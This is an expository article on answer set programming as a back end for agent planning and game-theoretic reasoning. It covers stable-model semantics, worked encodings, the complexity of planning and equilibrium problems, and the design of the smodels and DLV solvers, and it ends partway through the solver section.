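# Answer set programming as a back end for planning and game-theoretic reasoning by agents

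## What answer set programming is and what agents use it for

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming for search problems. The programmer writes rules that describe a solution, and a general-purpose program called the solver returns the sets of statements that fit those rules. Each set is an *answer set* (a "stable model" in older papers) and represents one solution. The rules for a particular problem are its *encoding*. Because only the encoding changes from one problem to the next, another program can use ASP as a back end by translating its problem into rules, calling the solver, and translating the answer sets back.

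Agents, meaning robots or programs that choose actions to reach a goal, use ASP mostly for planning. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) surveys some twenty-five years of this work and lists uses that include fault diagnosis, path-finding for several robots at once, planning under preferences or action costs, and robot task planning. *What Is Answer Set Programming?* (Lifschitz, 2008) describes a decision-support system that could solve planning and diagnosis tasks in the operation of the Space Shuttle. Research on games is a smaller field but still active. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) applies ASP to two-player games that involve chance.

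Answer set programming is attractive because its programs are short. Son and colleagues put the core of a classical planner at ten rules and one constraint, compared with thousands of lines in an imperative language. That comparison leaves out the solver's code, but whoever reduces a problem to answer set programming can use an existing solver.

### Rules

A rule has a head and a body, with the sign `:-` ("if") between them:

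```
robot(r1).  robot(r2).  broken(r2).
available(X) :- robot(X), not broken(X).
```

The first line contains three *facts*, which are rules with no body. In the second line, the comma means "and", and the capital letter marks X as a variable. The expression `not broken(X)` is *default negation*, which holds when `broken(X)` cannot be derived. So r1 is available and r2 is not. If someone adds the fact `broken(r1)`, it no longer follows that r1 is available. This cannot happen in classical logic, where adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. The theory of answer sets grew out of the attempt to define precisely what such rules mean.

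Default negation holds when the program cannot derive a statement, which is dangerous in some rules. Lifschitz repeats John McCarthy's example of a bus at a railway crossing. The rule `cross :- not train` lets the bus cross whenever the program cannot derive that a train is coming, even if the reason is a dead sensor. The rule `cross :- -train` is safer because the minus sign is *strong negation*, which requires the program to establish that no train is coming.

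Most encodings need only a handful of further forms.

| Form | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | `{ go(X) } :- available(X).` | Each available robot may go or stay |
| Choice rule with bounds | `1 { go(X) : robot(X) } 1.` | Exactly one robot goes |
| Integrity constraint | `:- go(X), broken(X).` | Discard any candidate in which a broken robot goes |
| Disjunctive rule | `go(r1) ; go(r2) :- alarm.` | On an alarm, r1 or r2 goes |
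| Minimisation statement | `#minimize { C,X : go(X), cost(X,C) }.` | Among the answer sets, prefer the cheapest |

The colon inside the braces sets a condition: `go(X) : robot(X)` expands into one atom for every robot. (An *atom* is a single statement such as `go(r1)`.)

### What makes a set of atoms an answer set

The definition comes from Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, and it works by guess and check. Take a program without variables and any set M of atoms, and suppose that M is exactly what is true. Then simplify the program accordingly:

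1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom a in M.
2. In the rules that remain, strip out all the `not` parts.

The result is the *reduct* of the program with respect to M. It contains no negation, so it has a unique smallest model. To compute this model, we start with the empty set and keep adding the heads of rules whose bodies already hold, until nothing changes. M is an answer set if this procedure returns M. Gelfond and Lifschitz interpret an answer set as a set of beliefs that a rational agent could hold with the program as its premises.

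Consider a program of three rules:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
r :- p.
```

Three atoms give eight candidates, few enough to check them all.

| M | Reduct | Smallest model of the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | `p.` `q.` `r :- p.` | {p, q, r} | no |
| {p} | `p.` `r :- p.` | {p, r} | no |
| {q} | `q.` `r :- p.` | {q} | **yes** |
| {r} | `p.` `q.` `r :- p.` | {p, q, r} | no |
| {p, q} | `r :- p.` | {} | no |
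| {p, r} | `p.` `r :- p.` | {p, r} | **yes** |
| {q, r} | `q.` `r :- p.` | {q} | no |
| {p, q, r} | `r :- p.` | {} | no |

The truth assignment in the {q, r} row satisfies all three rules, so it is a model in classical logic. It is not an answer set because nothing supports r when p is absent.

Adding the constraint `:- q.` discards {q} and leaves {p, r}. The constraint `:- not r.` would have the same effect. *Answer set programming and plan generation* (Lifschitz, 2002) states that, in general, the answer sets of a program with an added constraint are exactly the old answer sets that do not violate it. Adding an ordinary rule, by contrast, can create new answer sets. For example, adding the fact `r.` to the original three rules makes {q, r} an answer set.

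When an encoding should have an answer set but returns none, the programmer can delete the constraints one at a time until answers reappear. The last constraint deleted is a good place to look for the fault. If there is still no answer after all the constraints are gone, the fault is in the other rules. One possible cause is a rule like `p :- not p`. By itself, this rule has no answer set, because the candidate {} leads to {p}, and {p} leads back to {}. In a large program, such a rule rules out answer sets only when p has no other derivation, which makes it hard to spot.

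Choice rules require one addition to this definition. A choice rule `{a} :- B` becomes `a :- B` in the reduct if a belongs to M, and is dropped otherwise. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* instead treats the head `{a}` as an abbreviation for "a or not a". Under both formulations, an answer set can include or exclude a, so n free choices give 2ⁿ answer sets.

### Why circular support does not count

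Two rules are enough to separate ASP from ordinary propositional logic:

```
p :- q.
q :- p.
```

Read as implications, the rules "p if q" and "q if p" have two classical models, the empty set and {p, q}. Because the rules contain no negation, the reduct is the program itself for every candidate set. Its smallest model is the empty set, which is therefore the only answer set. The set {p, q} is not an answer set because each atom can be derived only from the other.

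ASP can express inductive definitions, which first-order logic cannot. Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński, in *Origins of Answer-Set Programming*, list this among the features that make ASP convenient for modelling, and it helps a great deal in encoding routes and networks. For example, Lifschitz gives a program for finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed tour that visits every vertex of a graph once. The program picks edges freely, forbids forks, and requires every vertex to be reachable from vertex 0. Suppose the chosen edges form two separate loops, 0→1→0 and 2→3→2. Vertices 2 and 3 are reachable only from each other, so no answer set contains the statement that vertex 0 reaches them, and the constraint rules out the candidate. If the same rules were read as classical implications, a model could include that statement even though no path exists, and the two loops would be accepted as a tour.

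### Guessing candidates and discarding bad ones

Nearly every encoding follows a pattern known in ASP papers as "generate, define, test". Choice rules generate candidates, ordinary rules derive the consequences of each, and constraints discard the candidates that break a requirement.

Lifschitz uses the exact cover problem as a small example in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*. Recast in terms of agents, the problem is to choose which of five crews to hire so that each of four jobs gets done exactly once. Crew p does jobs 1, 2 and 3; crew q does 2, 3 and 4; crew r does 1 and 3; crew s does 2 and 3; and crew t does 2 and 4.

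```
{ hire(C) : crew(C) }.
done(J) :- hire(C), does(C,J).
:- job(J), not done(J).
:- does(C1,J), does(C2,J), hire(C1), hire(C2), C1 < C2.
```

The choice rule alone yields 2⁵ = 32 answer sets, one for each selection of crews. The constraint that every job be done leaves 18 of these, and the constraint that no job be done twice then leaves one, in which the agent hires r and t.

If there were several solutions and crews had prices, a minimisation statement would rank the solutions by total cost. `#minimize { C,X : hire(X), cost(X,C) }` sums the costs in a *set* of tuples, each made of a cost and a crew. If the programmer leaves X out of the tuple, two hired crews that cost 5 each produce the same tuple, which the set contains only once, so the total is 5 instead of 10. The solver then minimises the wrong total without reporting an error. Statements can also carry priority levels, written `@1`,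 `@2` and so on, and the solver minimises higher levels before lower ones.

"Guess and discard" describes what the program means, but a solver that literally worked this way would be too slow to be useful. In a blocks-world example from Lifschitz, a robot with two grippers has to rearrange six blocks in three steps. Each block has seven possible destinations (the table or a block), so there are 42 possible moves per step, of which the robot may make at most two. That gives 904 options per step and about 739 million candidate plans. The solver smodels found a plan in 0.34 seconds on hardware from around 2000, using search methods similar to those of propositional satisfiability solvers.

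### Grounding, then search

The reduct requires a program without variables, and most solvers also work on such programs. *Grounding* therefore first replaces the variables in the rules with all relevant constants. The solver then searches for answer sets of the resulting program.

Son and colleagues show the effect on a rule for the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one:

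```
1 { move(Disk,Peg,T) : disk(Disk), peg(Peg) } 1 :- ngoal(T-1), T <= n.
```

The rule requires exactly one move at step T if the goal did not yet hold at step T−1. The *horizon*, n, is the number of time steps for which the programmer writes out the problem. With four disks and three pegs, the part in braces expands into 12 atoms for each T, and the solver must make exactly one of them true.

T occurs in the rule's body and produces a separate ground rule for every step, whereas Disk and Peg only expand inside the braces. The shortest solution for four disks takes 15 moves, so grounding for 15 steps produces 15 copies of the rule, each with 12 move atoms, or 180 in total. Most of these moves are illegal, and constraints elsewhere in the program have to exclude them. At the start, for example, all the disks are on one peg and only the smallest can move, to either of two pegs, so the other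 ten atoms must be ruled out. Grounders simplify the program as they work, but the ground program can still be far larger than the text the programmer wrote, and encodings often fail for this reason.

### What a planning problem is

A *fluent* is a property of the world that actions can change, such as "the suitcase is locked". A *state* settles every fluent as true or false. In the action language that Son and colleagues use, the description of a domain consists of three sorts of law:

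- *executability laws*, which give the conditions under which an action is possible;
- *dynamic laws*, which give the direct effects of an action;
- *static laws*, which relate fluents to each other at any one moment.

A planning problem consists of such a domain, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of conditions on fluents. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal.

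The running example is a suitcase with two latches, each with its own key. The suitcase is locked if either latch is down and unlocked if both are up. The five fluents are the position of each latch, whether the agent holds each key, and whether the suitcase is locked. Only 16 of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations are states, because the static laws determine the lock from the latches. Initially latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down, and the agent holds key 2. The goal is to unlock the suitcase, and the plan is a single action, opening latch 2.

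No law mentions that opening a latch unlocks the suitcase. The conclusion comes out of the definition of a successor state. If the agent performs action a in state s, then s′ is a possible next state when

s′ = Cl( E(a, s) ∪ (s ∩ s′) )

Here E(a, s) is the set of direct effects, s ∩ s′ is everything that keeps its old value, and Cl adds whatever the static laws imply. In the example, the direct effect is "latch 2 is up". Latch 1 and the keys stay as they were, and the static law implies "not locked". The unknown s′ appears on both sides of the equation, much as M does in the test for answer sets, so one guesses the next state and checks that the right-hand side gives the same state.

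An equation like this can have more than one solution. For example, a plant might have two pumps and a static law that whenever the plant is on and one pump is idle, the other runs. If everything starts switched off, turning the plant on leads to a state in which either pump 1 or pump 2 runs, and the laws do not determine which. If the goal is for pump 1 to run, turning the plant on is what Son and colleagues call an *optimistic plan*, one that can reach the goal but is not guaranteed to. The difference between possible and guaranteed success disappears when actions are deterministic, but it matters a great deal for an agent that cannot observe the outcome, because a plain encoding tests only whether a successful course of events exists. Such an agent needs a *conformant plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state and under every possible outcome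 of its actions.

### What a strategic game is

In a planning problem only one party chooses. *CP-nets and Nash equilibria*, by Apt, Rossi and Venable, describes strategic games as capturing the interaction of agents that each pursue their own interest. A finite strategic game has a finite set of players and, for each player i, a finite set of strategies and a payoff function uᵢ. All players choose their strategies at the same time. A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player, and uᵢ assigns player i a number for each profile.

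A profile s is a *pure Nash equilibrium* if no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ, where s₋ᵢ is the other players' unchanged strategies. For two players, *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) expresses this as each playing a best response to the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players can cooperate or defect. One common choice of payoffs is this, with the row player's number first:

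| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can go from 0 to 1 by also defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only pure equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

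Representing payoffs as yes-or-no goals instead of numbers is likely to add equilibria to a game, because a player whose goal is already met gains nothing by switching. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), each prisoner has a goal of this kind. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but there are others in which both prisoners meet their goals.

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium because at least one player can always do better by switching. A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to a player's strategies, and a *mixed Nash equilibrium* is a profile of mixed strategies in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. In the mixed equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player uses each option with probability 1/3. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least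 one mixed equilibrium.

An answer set can represent a pure profile directly, with one atom per player. Mixed profiles are harder to represent because they consist of real numbers, while an atom is either in an answer set or not. *Representing Strategic Games and Their Equilibria in Many-Valued Logics* (2016) instead uses logics that allow truth values between true and false, so it can write formulas that correspond to both pure and mixed equilibria.

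### Where the method came from

Gelfond and Lifschitz published their definition of stable models in 1988 to settle what negation means in Prolog, the main logic programming language. A Prolog program should have one intended model, so they held that their semantics did not apply to programs with several stable models.

One of Gelfond and Lifschitz's examples was already a game. The rule `win(X) :- move(X,Y), not win(Y)` declares a position winning if some move leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent. If the only move is from position 1 to position 2, the program has one answer set, in which position 1 is winning. Adding a move back from 2 to 1 produces two answer sets, one in which position 1 is winning and one in which position 2 is. In the game itself, neither side can force a win because play can continue forever. Gelfond and Lifschitz noted that their reading of the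 rule assumes a game without loops.

The name "answer sets" dates from 1991, when the same two researchers extended the definition to strong negation and disjunctive heads. Solvers took longer to develop. Marek and colleagues recall that two students at the University of Kentucky wrote what was probably the first working implementation, soon after 1989, and that it could handle programs of about 20 variables. Lifschitz recalls that smodels had a mixed reception when it appeared in 1996, since few people could see who would need software for programs with several stable models. Opinion changed when people used these programs for search problems, where several models mean several solutions, a change Marek and colleagues describe as turning a bug into a feature.

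Planning was one of the earliest of these uses. V. S. Subrahmanian and Carlo Zaniolo related plans to stable models in 1995. Two years later, Yannis Dimopoulos, Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler developed the idea and showed that it could compete with the general-purpose planners of the time. In 1999, two papers, one by Marek and Truszczyński and one by Niemelä, presented the approach as a distinct programming paradigm. *Answer Set Planning (Abstract)* (Lifschitz, 1999) gave its application to planning a name.

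The first encoding of games dates from the same year. In *Choice logic programs and Nash equilibria in strategic games*, De Vos and Vermeir (1999) presented programs without negation whose rule heads list several atoms, of which exactly one may hold. They showed how to write a strategic game in this form so that the program's stable models are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. They also proved that such programs are equivalent, with respect to stable models, to ordinary programs with default negation.

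## Deciding whether an agent problem fits: matching its complexity to the program

A translation into ASP is useful only if the program it produces stays small enough to ground and solve. Complexity theory can often predict this before anyone writes the program. It ranks both agent problems and kinds of logic program by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. If a problem ranks above a kind of program, the problem has no compact translation into that kind, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be equal.

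### NP, Σ2P and PSPACE

A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length or time is polynomial, so it grows like a fixed power of the input size, such as n³, and not like 2ⁿ. Deciding whether a robot can reach its goal within 20 steps is in NP because a plan serves as the evidence, and a computer can check the plan by simulating it.

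*Σ2P* contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that every reply satisfies a condition that is easy to check?" An example is whether some fixed plan works from every possible starting state. Having the plan no longer lets us verify the answer quickly, because 30 unknown fluents allow about a billion starting states. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" moves the question up one level, to Σ3P, Σ4P and so on.

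*PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all the levels just described. *NEXPTIME* lies above it and allows the evidence to be exponentially long.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as hard as everything in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Both terms describe the worst case, and solvers handle many instances of NP-complete problems easily.

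### What each kind of program can express

A *normal* program has at most one atom in each rule head. Deciding whether a ground normal program has an answer set is NP-complete, a result that *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008) credits to Marek and Truszczyński. The problem is in NP because a proposed answer set can be checked in polynomial time by forming the reduct and computing its smallest model. The problem remains NP-complete when choice rules and integrity constraints are added.

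Disjunctive programs are harder to check because the reduct can have several minimal models. A candidate M is an answer set only if M satisfies the reduct and no smaller subset of M does. "There is a set such that every smaller set fails" has the form of a Σ2P question, and the existence of an answer set is Σ2P-complete for ground disjunctive programs. The extra power comes from atoms that share a head and also support each other:

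```
a ; b.
a :- b.
b :- a.
```

The only answer set is {a, b}. If the programmer replaces the first line with `a :- not b.` and `b :- not a.`, the program has no answer set. This replacement preserves the answer sets when atoms in the same head never depend on each other in a circle, and the disjunctive program is then no more expressive than a normal one. To use the full power of Σ2P, programmers usually need saturation, a technique that checks a condition against all alternatives at once.

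Quantified ASP goes further by joining programs with the quantifiers "there is an answer set" and "for all answer sets". *Beyond NP* (Amendola, Ricca and Truszczynski, 2019) proved that evaluating normal programs joined by n such quantifiers, starting with "there is", is complete for level n of the polynomial hierarchy. With no limit on n, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

Variables raise the complexity again because a short program can have a huge grounding. An atom with ten arguments has ten billion ground instances over ten constants. For normal programs with variables but no function symbols, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, according to *Finite Groundings for ASP with Functions* (2024). A fixed limit on the number of arguments keeps the number of atoms polynomial, but a rule with many variables can still have exponentially many instances, all of which a candidate answer set must satisfy.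 With this limit, the problem is Σ2P-complete for normal programs and, according to *The Power of Non-Ground Rules in Answer Set Programming* (2016), Σ3P-complete for disjunctive ones.

These results treat the rules as part of the input. If a programmer writes the encoding once and then changes only the facts, the number of variables per rule is constant, so the ground program grows polynomially and the lower complexity classes for ground programs apply. The ground program can still be too large to be practical, since a rule with six variables over 100 constants has up to a trillion instances.

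### Where common agent problems belong

The main results for planning come from *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994), which covers STRIPS, a classic planning formalism in which actions have preconditions and effects, and from *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001). For games, *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2005) studies games given as payoff tables. *Using Answer Set Programming for Solving Boolean Games* (De Clercq, De Cock and colleagues, 2014) collects the results for *Boolean games*, in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and has a logical formula as a goal.

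Two of the game problems involve groups. A profile is a *strong equilibrium* if no group of players can deviate together so that every member gains. The *core* of a Boolean game is the set of profiles that satisfy this condition.

| Problem | Class | Ground program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, no bound on length | PSPACE-complete | Quantified, or a normal program for each horizon tried | Bylander |
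| Planning, polynomial bound on length | NP-complete | Normal | Eiter and colleagues |
| Conformant planning, polynomial bound | Σ2P-complete | Disjunctive | Eiter and colleagues |
| Pure equilibrium, full payoff table | Polynomial | Normal, or a plain scan of the table | Gottlob and colleagues |
| Pure equilibrium, one table per player and neighbours | NP-complete | Normal | Gottlob and colleagues |
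| Strong equilibrium, same tables | Σ2P-complete | Disjunctive | Gottlob and colleagues |
| Pure equilibrium of a Boolean game | Σ2P-complete | Disjunctive | De Clercq and colleagues |
| Non-empty core of a Boolean game | Σ2P-complete | Disjunctive | De Clercq and colleagues |

The entry for conformant planning applies when one can quickly tell whether an action has any possible next state. In some domains the static laws make this as hard as finding an answer set, and Eiter and colleagues showed that conformant planning is then Σ3P-complete, too hard for a single disjunctive program. They instead generate candidate plans with one program and check each with another. Plans that branch on what the agent observes are also harder to find. Hudson Turner proved in 2002 that finding one is PSPACE-complete even with a polynomial bound on its length.

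Finding a pure equilibrium is harder in Boolean games than in games with neighbour tables because a single player can have many more strategies. A player in a payoff table picks from a short list, so a program can test every deviation. A player who controls 12 variables has 4,096 strategies, and each further variable doubles that. According to De Clercq and colleagues, finding a pure equilibrium is Σ2P-complete even with two players whose interests are directly opposed. But if no player controls more than three variables, each has at most eight strategies, and a normal program can test them all.

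If the program is too weak for the problem, the encoding usually fails in one of two ways. It tests only one reply and returns "conformant" plans that work from just one starting state, or it lists every reply separately and the ground program becomes too large. Listing can still be the simplest solution when there are few replies. For example, five unknown fluents require only 32 copies of the plan's consequences.

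### Which games are easy

The "polynomial" entry for full payoff tables means polynomial in the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With 20 players and two strategies each, the table covers 1,048,576 profiles and contains about 21 million payoffs. Often a player's payoff depends on only a few others, the player's *neighbours*. If each player has three neighbours, separate tables for the 20 players need only 320 payoffs in total. Finding a pure equilibrium is NP-complete when the game is given in this smaller form.

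Gottlob and colleagues looked for limits on who influences whom that would make the problem easy again. Limiting the number of neighbours is not enough. The problem stays NP-complete even when each player has at most three neighbours and three actions, because such a game can represent any logical formula. The game has one player for each variable and one for each clause, and its payoffs leave some player able to gain by switching actions unless every clause is true.

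Forbidding cycles of influence is not enough either if a formula or procedure computes the payoffs. In the proof, players who are indifferent to the outcome set the variables of a formula. Two more players, T and H, can both be satisfied when the formula is true, but when it is false their interests are opposed, so one of them always wants to switch. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true, even though the graph of who influences whom is a tree.

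The problem can be solved in polynomial time when both restrictions hold, even in weaker forms. The number of neighbours may grow logarithmically with the size of the game's description, and the influence graph may contain cycles as long as it is close to a tree, meaning it has bounded treewidth or hypertree width. If the game is given as neighbour tables, closeness to a tree is enough by itself, since a player with many neighbours already has a large table.

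For each player, the method lists the combinations of the player's own and neighbours' actions in which that player cannot do better by switching. An equilibrium is a profile that matches an entry in every list. In an example by Gottlob and colleagues, five friends choose between a film and an opera. Pauline wants to be where Frank is, Robert wants to avoid Frank, and Mary wants to be with Robert. If Frank picks the film, Pauline follows and Robert and Mary go to the opera. If Frank picks the opera, these three choices are reversed. Both outcomes are consistent with Frank's list, and George's payoff never depends on his own choice, so he can choose either event in each case. This makes four equilibria out of 32 profiles. On a tree-like game, an algorithm can pass such lists from the leaves to the root and delete entries that do not match, without backtracking.

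Simple game structure helps less with strong equilibria. In games that are acyclic (in the broad sense used for hypergraphs) and have neighbour tables, checking whether a given profile is a strong equilibrium takes polynomial time, but deciding whether one exists is still NP-complete. This is one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than the general case, so a normal program is enough. An ASP solver is not automatically guaranteed to solve easy games efficiently, so the dedicated algorithm is the safer choice for a large tree-like game.

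### How a horizon can defeat the method

Each extra disk in the Towers of Hanoi adds a few facts to the input but roughly doubles the length of the plan. With 20 disks, the plan needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The move rule from the previous section expands into 60 atoms per step, one for each disk and peg, so a program with a sufficient horizon contains 62,914,500 move atoms, not counting the atoms that record where the disks are. The four-disk program had 180 move atoms.

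Hanoi is easy to solve with a short recursive procedure, but it is hard for answer set programming because an answer set has to contain the whole plan. Bylander shows how PSPACE algorithms avoid storing the plan. To test whether state B is reachable from state A in N steps, the algorithm tries every possible middle state and tests each half separately in the same way. For a million steps, it has to store only about 20 middle states at a time.

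A length bound helps only if it is small compared with the description of the domain. An input can easily include a large bound, since even 1,048,575 takes only seven digits to write. Bylander proved that planning stays PSPACE-complete when the input includes such a bound. Eiter and colleagues showed that conformant planning with such a bound is NEXPTIME-complete, and therefore provably intractable.

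Some domains have a naturally short horizon. If actions only make conditions true, never false, a shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are conditions. In the blocks world, a robot can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks, so n blocks need at most 2n moves. Having simple actions does not guarantee a short horizon. Planning is PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is NP-hard, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes its membership in NP as still open.

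Without a known bound on plan length, the absence of an answer set shows only that no plan exists within the horizon tried. The suitcase from the previous section has 16 states, so searching up to 15 steps is enough to determine whether a plan exists. With 50 independent fluents, the corresponding limit is about 10¹⁵ steps.

### Why probabilities fit badly

Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding one is PPAD-complete for two-player games. *PPAD* is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which no one has found a general polynomial-time algorithm.

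For ASP, representing the probabilities is a greater obstacle than the problem's complexity class. With three or more players, all the equilibria of a game can involve irrational probabilities even if every payoff is a whole number. An ASP atom cannot hold an irrational number, and as Goldberg notes in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), one first has to choose a format for the output. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites the result that computing an exact equilibrium with three players is complete for FIXP, a class of problems about finding fixed points of arithmetic functions. Only an approximate version of the problem stays in PPAD, as Yannakakis explains in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008).

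An encoding can restrict probabilities to a grid and accept approximate equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium probabilities of 1/3 are not multiples of 0.1, so a program that requires an exact equilibrium on that grid has no answer set. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, if both players use 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, either can gain 0.1 by switching. Each player has 66 mixed strategies on this grid. Steps of 0.01 reduce the possible gain to 0.01 but raise the number of strategies to 5,151.

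Finding a mixed equilibrium with particular properties is harder than finding any mixed equilibrium. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium, or has an equilibrium that gives a player at least a certain payoff. *EGuaranteeNash for Boolean Games is NEXP-Hard* (2013) shows that the corresponding question about guaranteed payoffs is NEXPTIME-hard for Boolean games.

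Probabilities are easier to handle when they are part of the input and the players choose only pure strategies. In a Bayesian game, where players have private information with known probabilities, an encoding can scale the expected payoffs to whole numbers. Finding a pure equilibrium in such a game is still NP-hard, and Conitzer and Sandholm showed that it is PSPACE-hard in stochastic games, where play moves between states at random.

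Probabilistic planning adds the difficulty of summing over many possible courses of events. If a robot's gripper sometimes fails, the quality of a plan is the total probability of the courses in which the plan succeeds. An answer set normally represents one course, and ten uses of the gripper, each of which can succeed or fail, produce 1,024. An ordinary encoding can test whether a plan succeeds in some course, and a conformant encoding can test whether it succeeds in all of them, but testing whether it succeeds with at least 90% probability requires adding up the probabilities of the successful courses.

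### Questions to ask about a new problem

1. **Are the unknowns discrete?** If the solution contains probabilities or other real numbers, decide whether a grid is accurate enough. If not, use a numerical method.

2. **How long can the shortest solution be?** Compare it with the size of the description, and look for an argument like the one for the blocks world. If the length can double with each added object, a plain horizon encoding will fail.

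3. **How does the input describe the problem?** Payoff tables, neighbour tables and formulas can put the same game in different classes.

4. **How hard is it to check a candidate?** A quick check calls for a normal program. A check against exponentially many replies suggests a disjunctive one, and further alternations suggest quantified ASP or several programs. The words "for every" do not settle this. Suppose an agent has to place cameras so that every route from the entrance to the vault passes one. Ordinary rules can derive which rooms an intruder can reach unseen, and a constraint can forbid the vault from being among them, so a normal program is enough. If the intruder instead has to visit a long list of rooms within a time limit, no quick check is known.

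5. **Does the problem have an easy structure?** For a tree-like game, or for the cheapest set of cameras that cuts off a single vault, a dedicated polynomial algorithm exists.

6. **How large will the ground program be?** For each rule, multiply the numbers of values that its variables can take, including the time steps. This gives an upper limit before the grounder simplifies anything, and a rule that reaches billions needs rewriting first.

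## Choosing a solver: what smodels, DLV and clingo contribute

A problem's complexity determines what kind of program it needs, but not which solver should run it. Smodels, DLV and clingo all search by assigning truth values to atoms, deriving what follows, and undoing earlier choices when they reach a contradiction. They differ in how they ground a program, how much they derive before each choice, and what they keep from a failed attempt.

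### smodels

Patrik Simons and Ilkka Niemelä developed smodels at Helsinki University of Technology. Simons (2000), in *Extending and Implementing the Stable Model Semantics*, dates its first public release to May 1995, a little earlier than Lifschitz recalls. A separate program, lparse, grounds the rules, and smodels then searches for answer sets. After every choice, smodels applies four rules of inference until nothing changes:

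1. If the whole body of a rule holds, the head is true.
2. If no rule for an atom can still apply, the atom is false.
3. If an atom is true and only one of its rules can still apply, the whole body of that rule must hold.
4. If an atom is false and all but one part of the body of one of its rules holds, the remaining part must fail.

The first two rules work forward from bodies to heads, and the last two work backward. Simons gives an example that uses all four:

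```
a :- b, not c.
d :- not a.
e :- not b.
```

If smodels assumes that d is true, it can derive the values of the other four atoms. No rule has c as its head, so c is false (rule 2). Only `not a` can support d, so a is false (rule 3). If b were true, a would follow, so b is false (rule 4), and therefore e is true (rule 1).

These inferences miss an *unfounded set*, a group of atoms that support only each other. With the rules `p :- q` and `q :- p`, both atoms have a rule that could still apply, so the second inference rule does not make them false. Smodels therefore also computes an upper bound on the set of atoms that could be true. It starts from the empty set and adds every atom that some rule could still derive, treating `not x` as satisfied unless `x` is already true. Since `p` and `q` never enter this set, smodels makes them false.

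For each atom, smodels stores a *source pointer* to the rule that first brought it into the upper bound, and rechecks the atom only when that rule fails. This avoids recomputing the upper bound after every assignment, which would be slow.

Before making a choice, smodels uses *lookahead*. It temporarily assumes that an undecided atom is true, then that it is false, and derives the consequences. If one assumption leads to a contradiction, the opposite must hold. If neither does, smodels counts how many atoms each value would settle, and it chooses the atom whose smaller count is largest. For example, if 20 atoms are undecided, an atom that settles five (including itself) under either value leaves at most 2¹⁵ + 2¹⁵ = 65,536 combinations. One that settles 12 when true but only itself when false leaves up to 2⁸ + 2¹⁹ = 524,544. Smodels chooses the first atom because its smaller count is five,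 compared with one for the second.

Smodels also introduced choice rules and constraints on numbers. To require that at most three of 20 robots move at once, ordinary constraints have to forbid each of the 4,845 groups of four. A *cardinality constraint* does the same in one line:

```
:- 4 { moves(R) : robot(R) }.
```

To enforce a limit of three moving robots out of 20, the solver only has to count the atoms that are true. Once three are true, it makes the other 17 false. A *weight constraint* adds up weights instead, for example to limit the load of a vehicle. When minimising costs, smodels stores the best answer set found so far and abandons any partial assignment whose cost is already as high.

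The weakness of smodels is that it keeps almost nothing from a failed attempt. Simons describes a program made of two parts with no atoms in common, the first with many answer sets and the second with none. A solver that always starts with the first part goes through every answer set of that part and fails on the second part each time. Simons added a test that lets smodels skip choices unconnected to a contradiction, but the test only recognises parts that share no rules.

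### DLV

*DLV*'s developers describe it as the first system to support answer sets for full disjunctive programs with negation and constraints. Work on it began in Vienna at the end of 1996. *The DLV System for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, by Leone, Pfeifer and colleagues, divides the system into a grounder, a model generator and a model checker, with a further module for costs.

DLV differs from smodels most in its grounder. Lparse, the grounder for smodels, accepts only *domain-restricted* programs (Niemelä, Simons and Syrjänen, *Smodels*), in which every variable in a rule must also occur in a predicate that gives its possible values. Lparse creates a copy of the rule for each combination of those values. DLV finds the values while it grounds, using database join methods, and creates only rules that could apply.

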